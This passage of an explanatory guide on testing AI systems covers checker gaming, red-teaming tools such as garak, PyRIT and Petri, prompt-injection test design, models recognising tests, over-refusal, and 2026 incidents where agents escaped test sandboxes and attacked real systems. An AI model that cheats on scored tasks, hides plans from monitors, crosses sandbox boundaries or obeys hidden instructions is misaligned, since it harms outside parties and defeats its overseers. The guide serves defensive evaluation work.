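| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, but any cheating that METR missed would inflate it. The suite also has few long tasks, with only five of the 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

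### How well the remedies work

The most useful remedy is probably a held-back check, which the developer never uses to train the model or choose its answers. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but they needed it only occasionally, and it showed that training should have stopped around step 240. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak checker, the training score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier. The held-back check should also not use the same rubric as the training check, or it will miss whatever that rubric omits.

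A held-back check becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between versions of a system. If the support company tries 50 sets of instructions and keeps the one that scores best on its held-back questions, it is also selecting for instructions that benefit from that check's mistakes. The company needs new questions for the final measurement.

Varying the criteria during training helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30–50% of the rubric at each training step, so that no single shortcut always earned a reward. On science questions, leaving out about half reduced the decline in the stronger judge's score from 21.5 to 16.4 points. But on medical questions, leaving out 60% gave slightly worse results than using the full rubric.

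Adding more judges gives mixed results. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that training on the average score of several judges did no better than training on the score of the best single judge. Giving confident judges more weight and dropping answers on which the judges disagreed did help. But *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a model can learn to refuse questions it could answer correctly because its judge rated that kind of answer as doubtful. Using a panel doesn't fix this if all its judges rate those answers the same way.

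Human review of samples can reveal faults that models overlook, including tests that let incomplete work pass, which optimisation is most likely to exploit. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents.

The samples also have to be recent, because correcting a pass rate for the checker's errors doesn't work if its error rates have changed. After 20 rounds in the training example, using the original error rates would give a corrected pass rate of 102%, although only 59% of answers were right.

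Developers can also keep some signals out of training, such as the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning may openly describe a plan to cheat, and penalising such plans could teach the model to hide them. METR credits OpenAI with not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, and finds it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

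The support company could treat repeat complaints the same way. If it never uses them to tune the assistant or the checker, a rise in customers asking where their refund is would still indicate a problem, even while the checker's pass rate is improving.

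## How do automated tools test a generative system for vulnerabilities?

Repeat complaints reveal a fault only after it has reached customers, but a vulnerability test can find it earlier. Software can send thousands of hostile requests overnight, though people still have to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak*, a paper on the scanner of that name, that a model without a policy has no failures to find. If the support company has never written down which refunds its assistant may approve, no tool can show that the assistant approved one wrongly.

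### The parts of a test

Suppose the company has upgraded its assistant so that it can look up orders and issue refunds. Any test of it has five parts.

| Part | What it does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Receives the attack | The model alone, or the whole assistant with its instructions, documents and tools |
| Source of inputs | Supplies the hostile requests | A stored library, a person or another model |
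| Delivery | Gets each request to the target | One message, a long conversation, a disguised wording or a document that the assistant reads |
| Grader | Decides whether each attempt succeeded | Keyword search, a classifier, a judge model or a check of the assistant's actions |
| Report | Records the results | A log of every attempt, a list of failures and summary figures |

Tests should usually target the whole assistant rather than the model alone, because the company's instructions and filters may stop an attack that works on the model, and its documents and refund tool create weaknesses that the model doesn't have by itself.

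Most tests look for one of these kinds of weakness:

- Forbidden content, such as abuse or help with a crime.
- Data leakage, such as another customer's address or memorised training text.
- Prompt injection, such as a command hidden in a customer's email.
- Misuse of tools, such as refunding an order that the customer never placed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises testers to start with a threat model, which describes the system, the people who interact with it and the harm that could follow. Every testing tool has a threat model built in, and its results can be misleading if that model is the wrong one. For example, a test in which criminals trick an assistant into emailing out company secrets shows little about whether the assistant might destroy records while working for an honest user.

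### Fixed libraries of attacks

The simplest design is a stored collection of known attacks. garak, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, works mainly this way:

1. The developer connects it to the target and chooses some probes. Each probe is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness.
2. Optional components called buffs alter the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.
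3. The scanner sends each prompt several times, because a model's replies vary. garak makes ten attempts per prompt by default.
4. Detectors grade the replies. Some search for keywords, and others are trained classifiers.
5. The scanner writes a full log, a separate log of the failures and a summary page.

Some detectors can use an exact check. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and a criminal could register one of those names and fill the package with malicious code. garak can detect these recommendations by looking up the package name in the public registry. Keyword detectors are much weaker because they match only the signs that somebody listed in advance.

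Stored attacks also become outdated. Derczynski and colleagues warn that developers train their models to resist well-known prompts, so scores on a fixed set can keep improving while the set becomes less like real attacks. According to garak's *FAQ*, scores from different probes aren't comparable. A 20% failure rate on one probe and 5% on another may only mean that the first probe's prompts were more effective.

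It also helps to know what the target does when nobody attacks it. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature, still experimental in July 2026, that separates the attack technique from the behaviour sought. One technique can then test many behaviours, and the scanner can check whether the target would have produced each behaviour when asked directly. If the support assistant gives out other customers' addresses whenever someone asks, the leak doesn't depend on the attack technique.

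### Attacks that adapt to the replies

A human attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit, can imitate this by using one model to attack another:

1. The tester supplies an objective or some opening prompts, and chooses an attack strategy.
2. The software sends a message, after disguising or translating it if the tester wants.
3. A grader scores the reply.
4. If the attack failed, the attacking model reads the reply and writes another message.
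5. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of turns, and the software stores the whole conversation.

Strategies differ mainly in how they search for vulnerabilities. One starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, while another follows several lines of attack at once and drops the least promising.

This flexibility requires more work from testers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a hands-on review by an industry body, reports that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, so testers have to build their own. They also have to choose the attacking model carefully, because many well-known models refuse to write attacks and others write poor ones.

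### Models that write the test cases

A model can also write a large set of test questions before the test begins. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to detect offensive replies, and found tens of thousands of such replies. Their methods ranged from prompting the model for questions to training it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for questions that drew an offensive reply. A model trained this way may settle on a few questions that work, so the test can be narrow even when a high share of its questions succeed.

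The writing model doesn't have to be powerful. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had provoked toxic replies. It provoked toxic replies from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. The tested models are old, and developers had already used the same conversations to make models safer. The researchers therefore designed garak to save its successful attacks so that users can retrain the writing model on newer material.

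Red Hat, a software company, offers a current version of this design. It generates test data for several categories of harm, and then a garak-based tool runs the attacks.

### Auditing agents

Some failures only appear in longer scenarios, such as when an assistant makes a mistake and later lies about it. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for such failures. Each audit involves three models: the target, an auditor that simulates the scenario and plays everyone else in it, and a judge.

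1. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing the situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor invents the details, including the target's instructions, the user and any tools.
3. It talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. If the target refuses or the conversation stalls, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
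5. The judge scores the transcript for different kinds of behaviour and cites the messages that support each score.
6. People read the transcripts that look most interesting.

Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 kinds of behaviour to score. A full audit usually takes a few hours. The first published trial, reported in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), produced 555 transcripts for each of 14 models, or 7,770 in total, too many for people to judge them all. Five judges scored every transcript.

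The auditor needed a lot of correction during development. Early versions produced leading questions, set up obviously artificial scenarios or stopped after one refusal. The judge also made up details, but did so much less often once Anthropic made it extract quotations before writing its summary.

A target that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before they reach the target. With both in use, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. A drop of that size would lower a rate of 30% to about 16%.

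The more realistic scenes hid the opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models missed them. A model that never notices a tempting file gets the same good score as one that notices it and behaves well.

Version 3.0 of Petri introduced an add-on called Dish, which can run an audit with the model's real instructions and the real software around it, according to Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also built a tool on Petri that simulates realistic deployments.

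### Agents with tools and documents

An assistant that can issue refunds could do damage during a test, so the company should give it a mock environment. A simple test of prompt injection might work like this:

1. A developer builds copies of the order database, email system and refund tool. They respond normally but hold only invented data and can't move real money.
2. The developer hides an instruction in a document that the assistant has to read, such as a supplier's delivery note.
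3. The software gives the assistant an ordinary task, such as checking whether a kettle has arrived.
4. Afterwards, it compares the log of tool calls and the final state of the database with what the task required.

This shows whether the assistant did its job and whether it followed the hidden instruction. Both results matter because an assistant that did nothing would pass the security check.

Checking the database is also more reliable than reading the assistant's replies. The assistant might write "I've refused that request" after issuing the refund, or say it issued a refund that never went through. Code can determine exactly what happened, but somebody has to build each environment. Petri avoids that work by having a model make up the tools' results, though these may be less consistent than a real database's. Anthropic admits that its simulated tools are still not fully realistic.

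Scanners have begun to target agents too. garak now includes a probe that takes a list of an agent's tools, or asks the agent what tools it has. An attacking model then looks for a weakness in each tool and makes up to five attempts by default, each in a new conversation that draws on the earlier failures. The probe is off in default scans. It judges success through conversation with the agent, which provides less evidence than a test that can inspect the database.

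PyRIT has the same limitation, as the Cloud Security Alliance found when it compared the toolkit with its own guide to testing agents.

| What the tester wants to know | Does PyRIT cover it? |
|---|---|
| Does the agent agree to act outside its role? | Yes, with suitable prompts and graders |
| Can someone gradually change its goal? | Yes, over several turns |
| Does a false memory affect it later? | Yes, but only as far as its replies show |
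| Does it misuse a tool? | Partly; PyRIT sees what the agent writes, not the tool call |
| Does its behaviour change over a long task? | Partly; there is no automatic detection of gradual change |
| What do its stored memory and permissions contain? | No |
| How do several agents behave together? | No |

The reviewers set up PyRIT with GPT-4, an old model, but a newer target wouldn't close the gaps in the table because they come from the toolkit's design. With extra programming, a tester can connect PyRIT to an agent's own logs or a mock environment.

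### Ready-made tests or flexible frameworks?

CSET reviewed 23 tools and related resources. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target, while five could only assist testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET placed the tools that run tests between two extremes.

| | Fixed benchmark | Flexible framework |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's example | garak | Inspect, from AISI |
| Test inputs | Included | Supplied by the testers |
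| Threat model | Built in | Largely up to the testers |
| Changing the attack in response to replies | Limited | Possible, with extra code |
| Skill needed | Modest | Programming and test design |

CSET's description fits garak's stored prompts better than its newer adaptive probes. Derczynski and colleagues also reject the word "benchmark" because they want people to use garak to explore a system's weaknesses, not to rank models. A small company could run a ready-made scan this week. Testing its own refund rules would take longer but probably reveal more about its assistant.

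More than half of the tools used AI to grade replies, and CSET found none that explicitly provided for human grading. It also found no discussion of how reliable the AI graders were. garak has since partly addressed this. garak's *Reporting* explains that the tool's margins of error account for a detector's recall and specificity when these are known, and otherwise assume that the detector is perfect.

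### One scan report, from failure to fix

Suppose the support company runs four probes against its assistant, with ten attempts per prompt.

| Probe | Prompts | Attempts | Failures | Attack success rate | Prompts that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 80 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 6 |
| Other customers' data | 60 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 4 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 40 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 10 |
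| Refunds outside the policy | 20 | 200 | 26 | 13% | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 25 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that, according to the grader, produced the unwanted behaviour. The overall 5% is a poor summary because it mixes two fairly good results with two bad ones. garak avoids this problem when it uses the lowest grade as the combined grade.

The last column matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a prompt succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, garak estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed as

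hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A prompt that worked once in ten attempts has a hit@1 of 10%, a hit@5 of 50% and a hit@10 of 100%. For the hidden instructions, the average hit@10 is 10 out of 40, or 25%, compared with an attack success rate of 15%.

A developer could investigate the hidden instructions as follows:

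1. **Read the failures.** In six of the 60, the assistant only quoted the hidden instruction while refusing to follow it, so the grader was wrong. The other 54 came from nine prompts, all of which hid the instruction in a note attached to a return.
2. **Reproduce the fault.** Using the same model version and settings, the developer runs those nine prompts 20 times each. The attack works in 106 of 180 attempts (59%), close to the original 54 of 90 (60%).
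3. **Fix it.** The company's software had been pasting customers' notes in among its own instructions. The developer labels the notes as customer material, and also restricts the look-up tool to the current customer's orders.
4. **Retest.** The nine prompts now fail every time. In 400 attempts with 40 new prompts of the same kind, the assistant still follows the hidden instruction eight times, but it can't reach another customer's data. The developer also runs some ordinary returns to check that the assistant still reads the notes.

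The restriction on the tool is the more dependable part of the fix because it works even when the model follows hidden instructions. The new prompts were also important, because with only the original nine, the developer might have concluded that the assistant no longer followed such instructions at all.

The refund failures have a different cause. When the developer asks for the same refunds without an attack, the assistant usually grants them. It never had the rule limiting refunds, so the company should put that rule in the refund tool.

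### Automated and human testers

Automated tools can make far more attempts than people, but they don't necessarily find more distinct faults. In the example, all 54 genuine failures had one cause. *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* describes how DefectDojo, a tool for tracking security problems, imports garak's results and merges all hits from the same probe, target and detector into one finding. The number of findings is still only a rough count of faults, because two probes can expose the same fault and one probe can expose several.

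The tools' developers have mostly published attack success rates and behaviour scores, which don't show whether people or software find more distinct faults. Their experience suggests that each is better at part of the job. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, reports that automation covers more of the possible risks and helps estimate how often a failure occurs. People seem better at deciding what to look for. Anthropic found that models weren't particularly good at inventing high-level strategies for Petri, although they could turn one human idea into many variations. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise expects an expert to direct PyRIT and investigate what it finds.

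A company could make its own comparison by giving human testers and a tool the same target and counting the distinct faults each finds. Suppose the tool finds 12, the people find eight, and four are on both lists, so they have found 16 between them. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives 12 × 8 / 4, or 24 faults in total, which leaves eight undiscovered. This assumes the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the easy faults, the overlap is too large and the true total is probably higher than 24.

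### Testing at each release

Some large developers now run these tools routinely. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic hopes the move will make the results more credible to other organisations. Microsoft's red team had used its toolkit in more than 100 operations by 2024, including for its Copilot products and the release of its Phi-3 models, according to *PyRIT* (2024).

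It is less clear what ordinary companies do. Red Hat claims that most organisations either skip adversarial testing or rely on occasional manual tests, but it gives no source and sells a product for such testing. The technical obstacles to automated testing are fairly small. Other software can start a whole test in Red Hat's system with one command, and the Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT scripts fit easily into the automatic checks that programmers run before a release.

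Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, recommends keeping the attacks that have succeeded and running them again after each change to the prompts or tools. This regression testing catches old faults that come back. The support company could do it after every change and save full scans for new models, new tools and major releases.

Such tests are less predictable than ordinary software tests because the system's replies vary randomly. If an attack still works 5% of the time, ten independent attempts will all miss it about 60% of the time, so the company could release a faulty version and then see the same test fail the next day. It would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of catching the fault. The extra attempts are cheap, and worth making for serious faults. If each attempt uses 2,000 tokens at $1 per million, the 2,000-attempt scan costs about $4. Reviewing its 100 failures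 at two minutes each would take a person more than three hours.

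## What does an automated vulnerability test prove?

If an attack makes the support company's assistant approve a forbidden refund, and works again when repeated, the test has proved that the assistant has a weakness. A run without failures proves much less, because it gives only a likely upper limit on how often the assistant fails on inputs like the ones the tool tried.

### What a clean run rules out

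Suppose the company tries 300 different attacks and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. This is the same 3/*n* rule that applies to a detector's false positives. A rate of 1% would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

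| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

At 2,000 tokens per attempt and $1 per million tokens, even the attempts in the last row would cost only about $6,000, so paying for them is easier than meeting the rule's conditions.

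The attempts have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 prompts make 300 attempts, but if each prompt works either every time or never, the company has run only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 10%. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the limit for 300 independent attempts doubles to 2%.

Test inputs must also resemble real ones, and simulated users often behave differently from real users. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which 451 people and 31 language-model simulators played airline and shop customers. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's. Customer-service agents also scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Attackers are even harder to simulate, because they change their methods when the old ones stop working.

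Outside testers may also have too little time to try many kinds of input. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four working days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, independent tests often need at least 20 working days.

### Repeated attempts

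An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The company's 300 clean attempts can't rule out a 1% failure rate, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

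Real attempts may not be independent. If 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen prompt 100 times gives a 1% chance of at least one success, while sending 100 different prompts gives a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do even better.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even when no attack succeeds, some prompts may have come closer than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to catch. For each prompt, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. Because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, they can often calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to write it.

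Most of the risk comes from the few most dangerous prompts, so the method uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*c*)

where *A* and *c* are constants fitted to those ten values. The left-hand side therefore shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 works 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. The left-hand side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and applying that factor again gives the forecasts.

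| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For a forecast of 2.1%, the true value could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 21%. Even a forecast this imprecise could warn a developer about a problem that a test with no failures would miss. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

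The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and the misuse experiments assumed that attackers don't adapt. The forecasts therefore help compensate for the small number of attempts in a test, but not for unrepresentative inputs. The models in these experiments are also old.

### Why attack success rates rarely compare

A single test can produce several attack success rates. For example, in the support company's scan, 20 of the genuine failures from the 40 prompts with hidden instructions might also have exposed another customer's data.

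| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt that the grader flagged | 60 of 400 attempts | 15% |
| An attempt that a person confirmed | 54 of 400 attempts | 13.5% |
| A prompt that worked at least once in ten attempts | 9 of 40 prompts | 22.5% |
| An attempt that exposed another customer's data | 20 of 400 attempts | 5% |

A supplier could honestly advertise the 5% while a competitor with an identical product reported 22.5%.

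Similar names can also refer to different measures. In garak, hit@5 is based on five separate attempts. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, reports ASR@5, the attack success rate in five-turn conversations.

An average can also hide large differences. Cisco (2026) reports spreads of about 80 to 89 percentage points behind its overall success rates for multi-turn attacks, and recommends monitoring each attack strategy separately. Rates from auditing agents need particular care because these agents search for failures. Anthropic warns that a model may have a lower rate partly because the agent didn't find the scenario most likely to make it fail.

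For a controlled comparison, OpenAI advises testers to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and to report the set-up. A common index can help with this. In December, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced one that combines four public evaluations with Artificial Analysis' own test of common attack techniques. Such an index can help the support company choose a model, but it doesn't test the finished assistant.

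### What refusal rates and single prompts miss

Many safety tests count refusals, although refusing isn't always the right response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety evaluation should measure whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but give no support to someone in crisis. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals.

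*RefusalBench*, which tests models on biology research prompts, shows how much the second measure matters. Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's main score is

share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

Grok 4.20 scores at least 0.92 on this measure and Kimi K2.6 scores at most 0.09, but the two would score about equally on a test that used only dangerous prompts.

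An agent can also avoid harm without refusing. *TACT-Bench* (2026) examined 100 runs in which an agent under attack had taken no forbidden action and left the database in the correct state. The judge model classified only 58 as explicit refusals, and two human annotators agreed with it 95% of the time on average. A run can also end safely because the agent gets confused, fails to complete an action or transfers to a human agent. An agent that was safe only because it got confused might cause harm after an upgrade makes it more competent, so testers should record both the outcome and the reason for it.

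Anthropic's other main criticism is that single-prompt tests miss gradual escalation. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that a model may handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. In Anthropic's example, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

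Anthropic therefore grades whole simulated conversations and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate. This rule is sensible, but it makes the failure rate depend on conversation length. If 1% of replies are inappropriate, independently of each other, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will fail.

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL measured how escalation affects agents that use tools. Their software, STING, splits a harmful goal into steps that look harmless and adapts its requests as the conversation develops. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that they tested STING on 176 scenarios. Some models completed harmful tasks at about twice the rate found in existing single-turn tests.

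### Models that recognise a test

A test result is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run. During the run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Recognition at that level wouldn't hide many failures on its own. If a model fails 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and none of the 20.6% it does, its measured failure rate is about 4%. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The true share of recognised tests is uncertain because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its risk assessment is that recognition may be more common than Anthropic believes.

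Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often engaged in "metagaming", which includes reasoning about how they are being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would ignore a warning in real use.

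### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking ability affected outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked.

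OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents across six of them. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
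- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who checked 1,000 random runs would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of them. Even the full review missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

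Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The model's claim to be in a simulation was therefore weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

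The UK's AISI also reported an incident in its tests of Mythos 5. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such exercises, along with other simulations based on the year's incidents. A separate test, Siren, places something useful just outside a deliberately weak sandbox, which is a closed environment for running software. These are some of the results for Mythos 5:

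| Simulation | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution | A severely harmful action | 82% |
| Coding tasks blocked by the sandbox | An attempt to cross the boundary | 59% |
| Siren | Misuse of something outside the sandbox | 25.8% |
| Simplified version of the Hugging Face attack | An attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% |

Models can also rank differently in different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was much lower than Mythos 5's in the hacking exercise (27%) but higher in the coding tasks (70%).

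None of these rates estimates how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary use. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) makes this point about Siren. In the hacking exercise, an auditing agent actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model correctly wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. The test therefore can't show whether the model would have done the same on a system it believed was real.

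### Isolating tests

The incidents suggest several precautions for anyone who tests an agent that can act outside a chat window:

- Block outside connections in the network itself, and check every route to the internet before the test begins.
- Use only invented data, and passwords that don't work anywhere else.
- Tell the agent which systems it may touch.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop any run that reaches an outside system.
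- Hold outside testing firms to the same rules. All four Anthropic incidents happened in environments built by one partner.

Clear instructions help a lot, but they can't replace a barrier. In Siren, recent Claude models accessed, tried to access or looked for things outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that this rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Even at 2%, 141,006 runs would include about 2,800 such cases. Siren's scenarios are unusually tempting, so the rate in real tests should be lower.

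One barrier may not be enough, since OpenAI's models broke through theirs. Siren puts a second sandbox around the first, so an agent that escapes the first still can't reach a real system. This is especially important when testers switch off a model's safeguards, as they often do to measure what it can do without them.

Tighter isolation can make a test less realistic. Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of its tests with internet access, and an agent confined to an imitation of the internet may more easily recognise that it is being tested. For the most capable hacking agents, the safety of outsiders should come first, even if the results become harder to interpret.

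The support company's problem is easier because it can test its assistant on copies of the few systems it uses. Its most likely mistake is to leave a working payment key in the copied refund tool, which would let a successful test attack send real money.

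## How is unusual use of a model detected?

Vulnerability testing covers only attacks that somebody has thought of, so the support company also has to watch how people use its assistant after release. It can look for known misuse and for unusual use. Known misuse is behaviour that the company has already seen or can describe, such as asking for another customer's address, and developers can train a classifier on examples to recognise it. Unusual use is any departure from a baseline, which is a record of normal use. Detecting it requires no examples of misuse, so this method can reveal abuse that nobody expected, but it also flags a lot of harmless behaviour. For example, an account that sends 100 messages at three in the morning might belong to a shop owner who has just heard about a product recall.

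The two kinds of alert need different follow-up. A classifier attaches a label, such as "attempted data theft", while a departure from the baseline shows only that something has changed, so someone still has to find out why.

### Messages, accounts and groups of accounts

| Level | What the software examines | What might raise an alert | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | The request and the reply | A request for another customer's card number | A harmful task split into harmless-looking requests |
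| One session or account | Number and timing of requests, tools called, payment details, network address | Looking up 300 customers' orders in an hour | Misuse spread thinly over many accounts |
| Many accounts | Similar wording, matching timing, shared payment cards | 200 new accounts sending the same prompt | A single serious case |

Much of the evidence at the second level is metadata, such as the time of a request or the address it came from, so software can check it without reading the conversation. RAND also recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given period. This caps the damage from a single account even if the unusual use goes undetected, but someone with 1,000 accounts can make 1,000 times as many requests.

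Harm can be invisible in any single message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked with these profiles, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The app presented all its profiles as human, but the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app to anyone reading one exchange.

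Patterns across accounts can have innocent explanations too. Thirty students might send the same homework question from one school network within five minutes.

### One account and a threshold

Suppose a kitchen shop that buys from the support company sends the assistant an average of 40 requests a day. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from day to day, is 8. Each day, the software calculates the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for the previous 30 days, and raises an alert if the day's requests exceed

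*μ* + 3*σ*

On a normal day, the threshold is 40 + 3 × 8, or 64. When a manufacturer recalls a kettle, the shop asks about 140 orders in one day and sets off an alert, although it has done nothing wrong.

Now suppose a thief has the shop's password and uses the account to copy the assistant's answers, making one more request each day than the day before.

| | Requests that day | Average of previous 30 days | Threshold | Alert? |
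|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 45 | 40 | 64 | No |
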